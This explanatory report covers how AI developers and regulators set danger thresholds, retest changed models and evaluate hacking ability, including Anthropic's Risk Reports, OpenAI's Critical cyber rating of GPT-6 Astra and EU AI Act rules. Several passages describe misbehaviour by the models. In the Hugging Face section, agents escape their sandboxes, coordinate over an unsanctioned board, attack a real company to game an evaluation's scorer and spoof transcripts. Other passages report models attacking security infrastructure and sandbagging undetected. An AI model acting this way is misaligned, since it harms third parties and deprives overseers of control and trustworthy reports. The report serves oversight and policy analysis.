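In February 2025 Google dropped both intervals. It said it would test its most powerful models regularly, and might test more often or adjust the alarm if progress became too fast for the margin. This makes sense because the right margin depends on the speed of progress, but without a fixed interval outsiders can't tell whether a test is overdue.

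That year, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. An early alert is meant to prompt this kind of preparation, but it cannot show how much time is left before a model reaches the critical level.

Google's current framework, from 2026, ties a full reassessment to significant improvements in a new version of the model. This saves effort on trivial updates. However, a better scaffold built by someone else makes the old version more useful without producing a new one, so Google would have to watch for such improvements separately.

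### The assumption that warning signs come early enough

*Declare and Justify*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), sets out the assumptions behind this approach. Evaluators who test an existing model must assume that they have thought of the serious threats, that their harmless tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that they have elicited the model's full ability. An early alarm requires further assumptions about models that do not exist yet. Evaluators must assume that a simpler ability, or precursor, always appears before the dangerous capability, that they can detect it, and that it appears early enough for the company to test again and respond before the danger arises.

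The length of that gap is the hardest part to verify. Suppose models learn to write exploits for simple programs before they can break into a well-defended network. Evaluators can record when the simpler skill appears, but they can't measure the gap until a model acquires the harder one. They can study the gaps between earlier pairs of skills, but those may be a poor guide to the next pair.

The gap can also be very short if a task needs several skills and the model lacks only one, as in the example of the six-step weapons project. METR's time horizons have grown steadily for years, which is some evidence that general ability improves smoothly, but this trend averages over many tasks. GPT-5 tended to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others of similar length, so particular skills could still improve abruptly.

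Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the developers cannot. They believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so a strict regulator would have to halt much development immediately. Readers who reject that conclusion can still accept the demand for disclosure. If a company published how much warning it expected, outsiders could compare that prediction with what the next few models did.

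### Risk Reports instead of scheduled tests

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026 and no longer ties retesting to effective compute. It writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they tend to behave, what safeguards apply, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

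Anthropic explained that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But some models came close to a threshold and remained in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also concluded that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had planned for higher thresholds, and that stopping alone could let less careful developers set the pace of AI development.

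Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic itself judges what is significant, rather than using a figure such as 4×.

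Since July 2026, a Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The latest report could therefore be about seven months out of date just before the next one comes out. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows almost fourfold in that time. The separate analyses should cover the largest changes if the company recognises them.

The reports cover some models that the public cannot use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. A rule that required disclosure only at release would not have required Anthropic to disclose this model.

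Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic used two of those amendments to rewrite its threshold for automated research, the point at which AI can take over or greatly speed up the work of AI researchers. Anthropic worries that such AI could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. The company has struggled to define the threshold, even though it employs the researchers in question and has all the relevant records.

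In 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. It estimated the average by multiplying yearly growth in training compute (4.2×), better algorithms (2.8×) and post-training enhancements (3×), which gives about 35×. Two years of that is 35², or very roughly 1,000×.

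Anthropic also had an early-warning test for both thresholds. It considered both ruled out as long as a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By February 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Once models passed the early-warning test, Anthropic had no equally clear way to measure how close they were to the thresholds.

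Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, which a model would reach if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress and gave an example.

Suppose training compute grows 3× in a normal year and algorithms become 3× more efficient, so effective compute grows 9×. Because growth compounds, two normal years produce 9 × 9 = 81× growth. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means growing 81× in one year, not 18×.

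Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow 9× in a year. With training compute still growing 3×, effective compute would grow 27×, which is a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81× without extra training compute, efficiency would have to grow 27×, or three years' worth of growth in one year. Doubling research effort might not even double the pace of algorithmic progress, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.

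The April version also added that models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It assessed acceleration by comparing actual or expected progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and it may fall over time as the easier discoveries run out.

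That possibility led to the July revision. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much was 9× a year, and without AI it would by now have slowed to 3× a year. If AI keeps progress at 9×, it has doubled the rate, because two years of progress at 3× also give 9×. Under the April wording this could cross the threshold, although a chart of progress would show no acceleration. The July wording also requires progress at double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In this example that would be 81× a year, so the threshold is not crossed.

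Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. If other factors keep cancelling the acceleration, progress may continue at the same pace. This is a good reason for the change, but the threshold now describes the whole course of AI development, of which the model is only one cause. The same model, giving researchers the same help, could be above the April threshold and below the July one because AI research had become harder for other reasons.

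The threshold also depends partly on a forecast, since Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Testing each model on its own therefore could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold.

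A forecast can give more warning than a test because it can be made before the dangerous model exists. In this case the warning may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late, which is slightly longer than it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double.

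### Fixed tests or arguments

The move from fixed tests to written arguments has divided commentators. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund are particularly concerned that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They also complain that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

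Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more positive view. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. They thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, since a footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

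Mowshowitz had criticised the rewrite, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the August edition, he writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of the risk reports in the new system, because this one disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to reveal. He adds that his view depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

Fixed tests let outsiders check whether a developer did what it promised. Anthropic, for example, had to admit that it missed a three-month deadline. The 6× margin in its 2023 policy looked just as precise, but in at least one field the tests had never been designed to establish it, so a reader of the policy would have had more confidence in that number than Anthropic's own evaluators did.

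An argument protects the public only if somebody is able to reject it, even if it incorporates new evidence and states what is uncertain. METR has shown that outside reviewers can do this. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR needed non-public material to judge this, and most readers of a Risk Report do not have such material.

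Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any report that covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. This rule is awkward to apply because Anthropic announced in November that the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its safety policy, can also request a review of any report, but that review may be private. An unfavourable review does not prevent a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Their decision needs approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

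## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and the Astra models

Hacking is easier to test than weapons-making or automated research, because evaluators can build a network and see whether a model can break into it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Astra and its successor on a network it had built for the purpose.

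### High and Critical

OpenAI last rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September the company judged Astra by the 2025 conditions. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of today's cyberattacks. It reaches Critical if it meets either the exploit condition, which concerns zero-day exploits (those using flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about), or the attack condition, which concerns planning and carrying out a whole attack.

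| | High | Critical: exploit condition | Critical: attack condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | For example, automate whole operations, or the discovery and use of flaws | Find flaws and write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" | Devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies" |
| Human involvement | Not stated, beyond "automating" | None | Someone gives "only a high level desired goal" |
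| Targets | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | "Hardened targets" |
| Tools | Not stated | "Tool-augmented" model | Not stated |
| Success rate, time and cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Starting access and active defenders | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and points out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. OpenAI could count that as High, because the definition gives automation only as an example, but it isn't required to.

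The Critical threshold is more specific about people and targets, but it doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts at $10,000 each from one that succeeds every time for $50. The exploit condition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

### Elicitation and retesting

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to publish the weights, the evaluators may also fine-tune the model. Because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

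The forum post objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper limit. It recommends adding a safety buffer, which is a cautious estimate of how much the result would rise with better elicitation. For example, if a model succeeds on 30% of tasks and better elicitation might add 25 percentage points, the developer would plan for 55%. OpenAI writes that it takes the uncertainty into account but gives no figure, though in its framework it suggests using a conservative upper bound for models that sandbag.

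OpenAI also needs tests that it can repeat often because, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore relies on automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI uses slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, to check whether the automated tests measure the right things. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. If every automated score is low, the group may conclude without further testing that the model is below the threshold, so an automated test that misses a capability may go uncorrected.

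The framework sets no fixed interval for retesting. A model may need a new assessment if a change in its use makes the old one "no longer reasonably applicable", for instance when OpenAI starts to allow fine-tuning, publishes the weights or adds a major feature. An incremental update needs a new assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI can only discover such an increase by running some tests on every update, which is another reason to automate them. OpenAI also promises to watch for progress in scaffolds that outsiders build and to revise its evaluations "as needed".

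### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models showed a hacking ability outside the test meant to measure it. The company was running many copies of its models as agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models write exploits. It meant to isolate each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

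Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR instead found that they broke in to learn how the program that scored ExploitGym worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

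The break-in had some features of the attack condition. The target, Hugging Face, was a real company that nobody had prepared for the exercise. No human directed the agents to attack it, so they had less guidance than the condition allows. Whether the attack met the rest of the condition depends on how well Hugging Face had hardened its systems and how novel the agents' strategy was. OpenAI had not classed any of the models involved as Critical, and Astra, the first model it did class as Critical, was not involved.

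The agents also worked as a group and exchanged over 70,000 messages, so some of what they achieved may have been beyond any one of them working alone. OpenAI's threshold refers to "a model", but an evaluator who tests one copy at a time could miss a capability that appears only when hundreds of copies share their findings. Running more copies takes more computing power, so whether such a capability appears depends partly on the budget.

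The incident also showed that evaluators can't always trust the records of a test. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Anyone who relied on those transcripts to judge what the agents had done would have been misled, however good the tasks were.

OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a propensity test, which gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. This result is not evidence that Astra lacked the ability. OpenAI cautioned in a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model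 may recognise tests.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Evaluators have good reason to switch such safeguards off, since they want to see the full capability. But this also removes protection for outsiders, so the test environment has to be secure enough to contain the capability evaluators are testing for.

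### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the threshold, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. Inconclusive evidence therefore triggers the safeguards.

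Whether doubt should be enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *L* the expected loss if the developer wrongly leaves the safeguards off, and *C* the cost of applying them when they aren't needed. Applying them is better if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or equivalently if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If wrongly omitting the safeguards would be 19 times as costly as applying them needlessly, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. To justify waiting until it was 95% sure, it would have to believe the reverse, that needless safeguards were 19 times as costly as a missed danger.

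Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The phrase is useful only if the developer has some idea of how much doubt is too much. OpenAI gave no probability in its announcement and did not identify the results that changed its assessment, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have reacted the same way to weaker evidence.

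### What the decision changed

If a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. It was still planning the update on 18 August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

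OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met them, but a significant number of Astra's computing jobs were still on hold. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to these delays, so they don't measure how much delay the Critical threshold alone would have caused.

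From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with "cannot rule out", the burden of proof is on showing that the danger is absent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

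Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards. If the company can write a new standard as soon as a model seems to reach Critical, the halt could last only a day. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the response to Critical capabilities was still undecided. The pauses were real and expensive, but the framework gave outsiders no standard for judging them.

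### From doubt to a positive finding

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A company that waited for that finding before tightening its controls would have developed the model under its ordinary controls for those 25 days.

The evidence mostly concerned the exploit condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra took control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. During the evaluation, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led sessions, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system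 and turned them into working attacks.

Discovering unknown flaws is strong evidence, because a model can't have memorised them. The breadth of the capability is less certain, because OpenAI gave details of work on a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, whereas the condition refers to "many" critical systems. The company's plain-language summary is also slightly weaker than the threshold. It says Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which would allow an expert to choose the target and step in occasionally, while the exploit condition allows no human intervention.

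Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found large gains and a remaining limit. It included tests on real software and hardware as well as simulated attacks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack workflows | 27% | 59% |

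Neither model's success rate fell steadily from Easy to Hard, which suggests that the labels don't closely match how difficult the tasks are for models. The failures at the Elite level don't show that Astra was below Critical, because "all severity levels" refers to how much damage a flaw allows, and a severe flaw can be easy to find. The failures do make it less certain that Astra could defeat the best-protected systems, but the word "hardened" doesn't specify whether a model must be able to do that to count as Critical.

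OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI reports in the system card that when researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This hardly affects the finding that Astra is Critical, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming. It would matter much more if OpenAI wanted to argue that a later model was below the threshold. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical.

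### Zero Energy

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

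The institute later received a newer checkpoint (saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it completed the 32-step attack six times, up from three. The increase could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. But the new checkpoint also solved a range based on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. An evaluator who relied on the first checkpoint's results would have underestimated the newer one, even though both had the same name.

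The designers of these ranges included a weak path for models to find. AISI included no such path in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design. The network followed many practices that security experts recommend.

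AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards off and published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

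GPT-5.6 Sol can be compared directly with the Astra models because all three attacked the same network. The comparison with Mythos Preview is looser, since its published results are from other ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other developers' models.

When a model fails on a range with a known solution, the evaluator knows that the model missed something. Zero Energy had no planted path, so if AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on it, nobody could have been sure whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra runs showed that a way in existed, which made Sol's failures evidence that the model was too weak.

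GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy network in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate there at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence about how many other networks it could break into. If Zero Energy had been picked at random from all similarly protected networks, success there would show, with the same confidence, only that the model could break into at least 5% of them. The range also can't measure further gains in reliability, because both Astra models already solve it every time. AISI can still compare models by how quickly and cheaply they solve it.

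### The computing budget for each attempt

A model may fail a test because it runs out of its token budget, and this is more likely in longer attacks. UK AISI plotted the steps each model completed on The Last Ones against the tokens it used. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit. A score on this range therefore applies to a model with a particular token budget, and a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score.

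A tighter spending limit could have made the models look unreliable in the Zero Energy runs, even with the same weights and the same target network. If AISI had stopped every run at $100, the median costs imply that at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes and six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven would have counted as failures, unless the models had worked differently under that limit.

Giving a model a bigger budget for one attempt is also different from giving it more attempts. A model that continues an attempt can use what it has learned about the network, which it would have to rediscover if it started again. Multiplying the results of many short runs can therefore underestimate what a single long run would achieve.

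AISI's estimates of time horizons for hacking tasks also depend on a token budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the best models' horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Both the horizon and the newer doubling time assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of the maximum on The Last Ones. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but it will understate newer models' progress if they make better use of large budgets.

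OpenAI's threshold doesn't include a budget, but cost matters in practice. A company would hardly ignore a model that could break into hardened systems for $168, whereas an attack costing $100 million per target would concern only a few governments. Costs can also change quickly. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released less than three months apart.

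### Which test conditions the threshold covers

AISI believes its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The test is most relevant to the attack condition, because the models had to navigate a whole network without human help. Several features of the test affect how closely it matches that condition.

| Feature of the Zero Energy test | What the attack condition requires |
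|---|---|
| No human help during the attack | A person gives only a high-level goal |
| One simulated network, built to good security standards | "Hardened targets" |
| No planted route | "Novel strategies" |
| No active defenders | Nothing stated |
| Initial access, and more of it than planned because of a setup error | "End-to-end", with no starting point stated |
| Cyber safeguards off | Nothing stated |

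Switching off the safeguards was appropriate, even though the threshold doesn't mention them. The framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, and OpenAI considers safeguards separately when it decides whether a release is acceptable. The results show what the models can do, and AISI stresses that they don't reflect performance in public use.

The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation. "Hardened" usually describes how a system is configured, for instance with unnecessary services removed and permissions restricted. By that definition, Zero Energy qualifies even though nobody is watching it. But many important real networks have staff and software that look for intruders. They would have time to respond to an attacker who needs 15 hours, and a model that experiments freely might set off alarms. The test can't show how often the Astra models would succeed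 against such a network.

The extra access also makes the test less "end-to-end". AISI's ranges generally begin after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, so they don't test the ability to gain one. The setup error gave the models a further advantage, and measuring its effect would require runs without the error. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error doesn't explain why Sol failed, so the gap between the models is better supported than the claim that the Astra models could have carried out the whole attack from outside the network.

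These gaps don't overturn the Critical rating, because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions and OpenAI's evidence mainly concerned exploits. They would matter more for a model that failed. If a future model solved Zero Energy but failed on the same network with a security team on duty, OpenAI could class the model as Critical or not, depending on whether OpenAI took "hardened" to include the team.

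## When the law treats a changed model as a new one

A company that writes its own thresholds can also decide which updates to assess, but a law that puts duties on the developer of "a model" must define in advance which changes create a new one. If every change to the weights did, a developer would have to repeat all its duties after fixing a minor fault. If no change did, a developer could test and report on a weak early version, then train it into something far more capable.

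Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, so for them even the smallest fine-tune produces a different model. Lawmakers can't use a definition that strict, but they have no obvious substitute. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to asking whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. They conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and leave the choice to policymakers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that EU law doesn't make clear what counts as a model or how much change makes a new one.

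### Which models the EU's strictest rules cover

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, and the European Commission can also add models below that threshold to the class.

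This makes the threshold relative. The European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase (*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A model could therefore stop matching the most advanced models without becoming less dangerous. Anthropic's fixed comparison with the AI of 2023 avoids this problem.

A provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results, but bears the burden of proof. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. Like Google's critical levels, the classification describes how dangerous a model is without its safeguards.

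The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can now also fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or have a model withdrawn. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in sensitive areas. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) give the new dates.

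| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | In force and enforceable |
| General-purpose models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed to August 2028 |

### The same model from training to retirement

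The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes fine-tuning it, compressing it, and training a smaller version on its outputs. A provider can't avoid its duties by giving an update a new name, and it must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use.

The broad definition can also help providers. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a later deadline, which applies throughout their lifecycle. Under this wording, a company that turned such a model into a much stronger one in 2026 would seem to have until August 2027 to comply, provided it did not repeat the main training run.

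A provider that updates its own model needs to know whether the old evidence still holds. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers this in detail. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. Signatories must also keep a safety margin that allows for later improvements, weak elicitation and failed safeguards. The first two correspond to *e* and *u* in the formula for the size of a margin, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

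Evaluators have to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users will have. If a likely attacker could fine-tune the model, the evaluators should try fine-tuning it too. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging.

What a signatory has to do after a change depends on what happened:

| Event | Required response |
|---|---|
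| The model reaches a trigger point chosen in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or wider user access | Lighter tests, which can be automated |
| The company deliberately changes the model enough to undermine its safety case, for instance with more training, new tools or longer reasoning | A full assessment and an updated report before the change reaches the market |
| New methods or findings cast serious doubt on the earlier tests | A full assessment and an updated report within a reasonable time |
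| Six months pass | An updated report on the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

The third row covers results that go out of date while the weights stay the same, as the older steering results on the Mistral models did.

Each report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. A company might write that a model is below a hacking tier as long as nobody gives it more than 10 million tokens per attempt. If a customer's product later allows 100 million, the old result clearly no longer applies. Stating these conditions is more informative than setting an expiry date, because a model could go through several such changes in a month or none in a year.

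The main weakness of these rules is the word "materially", which appears throughout them. The provider first decides whether a change is material, and the AI Office may learn of the change only if the provider thinks it is.

### Reusing evidence from a similar model

The Code also reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. For instance, it doesn't need outside evaluators.

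To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. If the reference model later stops qualifying as safe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

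This is reasonable for a smaller model from the same family, since there is little point in spending a month testing Haiku for a skill that Opus lacks. But it relies heavily on short benchmarks, which may miss a strength in one narrow area or a model that deliberately underperforms.

A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if its provider never assessed it under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A new model that completes an assessment can then become the reference for the next one. Small permitted increases could therefore add up over several models, as they can with a series of open-weight releases.

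### The one-third rule

The rules are different if another company modifies the model. The European Commission considers that company the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The costs below are based on an assumed processor speed of 4×10^14 useful operations a second and a price of $2 an hour per processor.

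| Modification | Operations | Share of original training | Approximate cost | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune | 10^22 | 0.03% | $14,000 | No |
| A $5 million project | 3.6×10^24 | 12% | $5 million | No |
| Anything above the line | More than 10^25 | More than 33% | More than $14 million | Yes |

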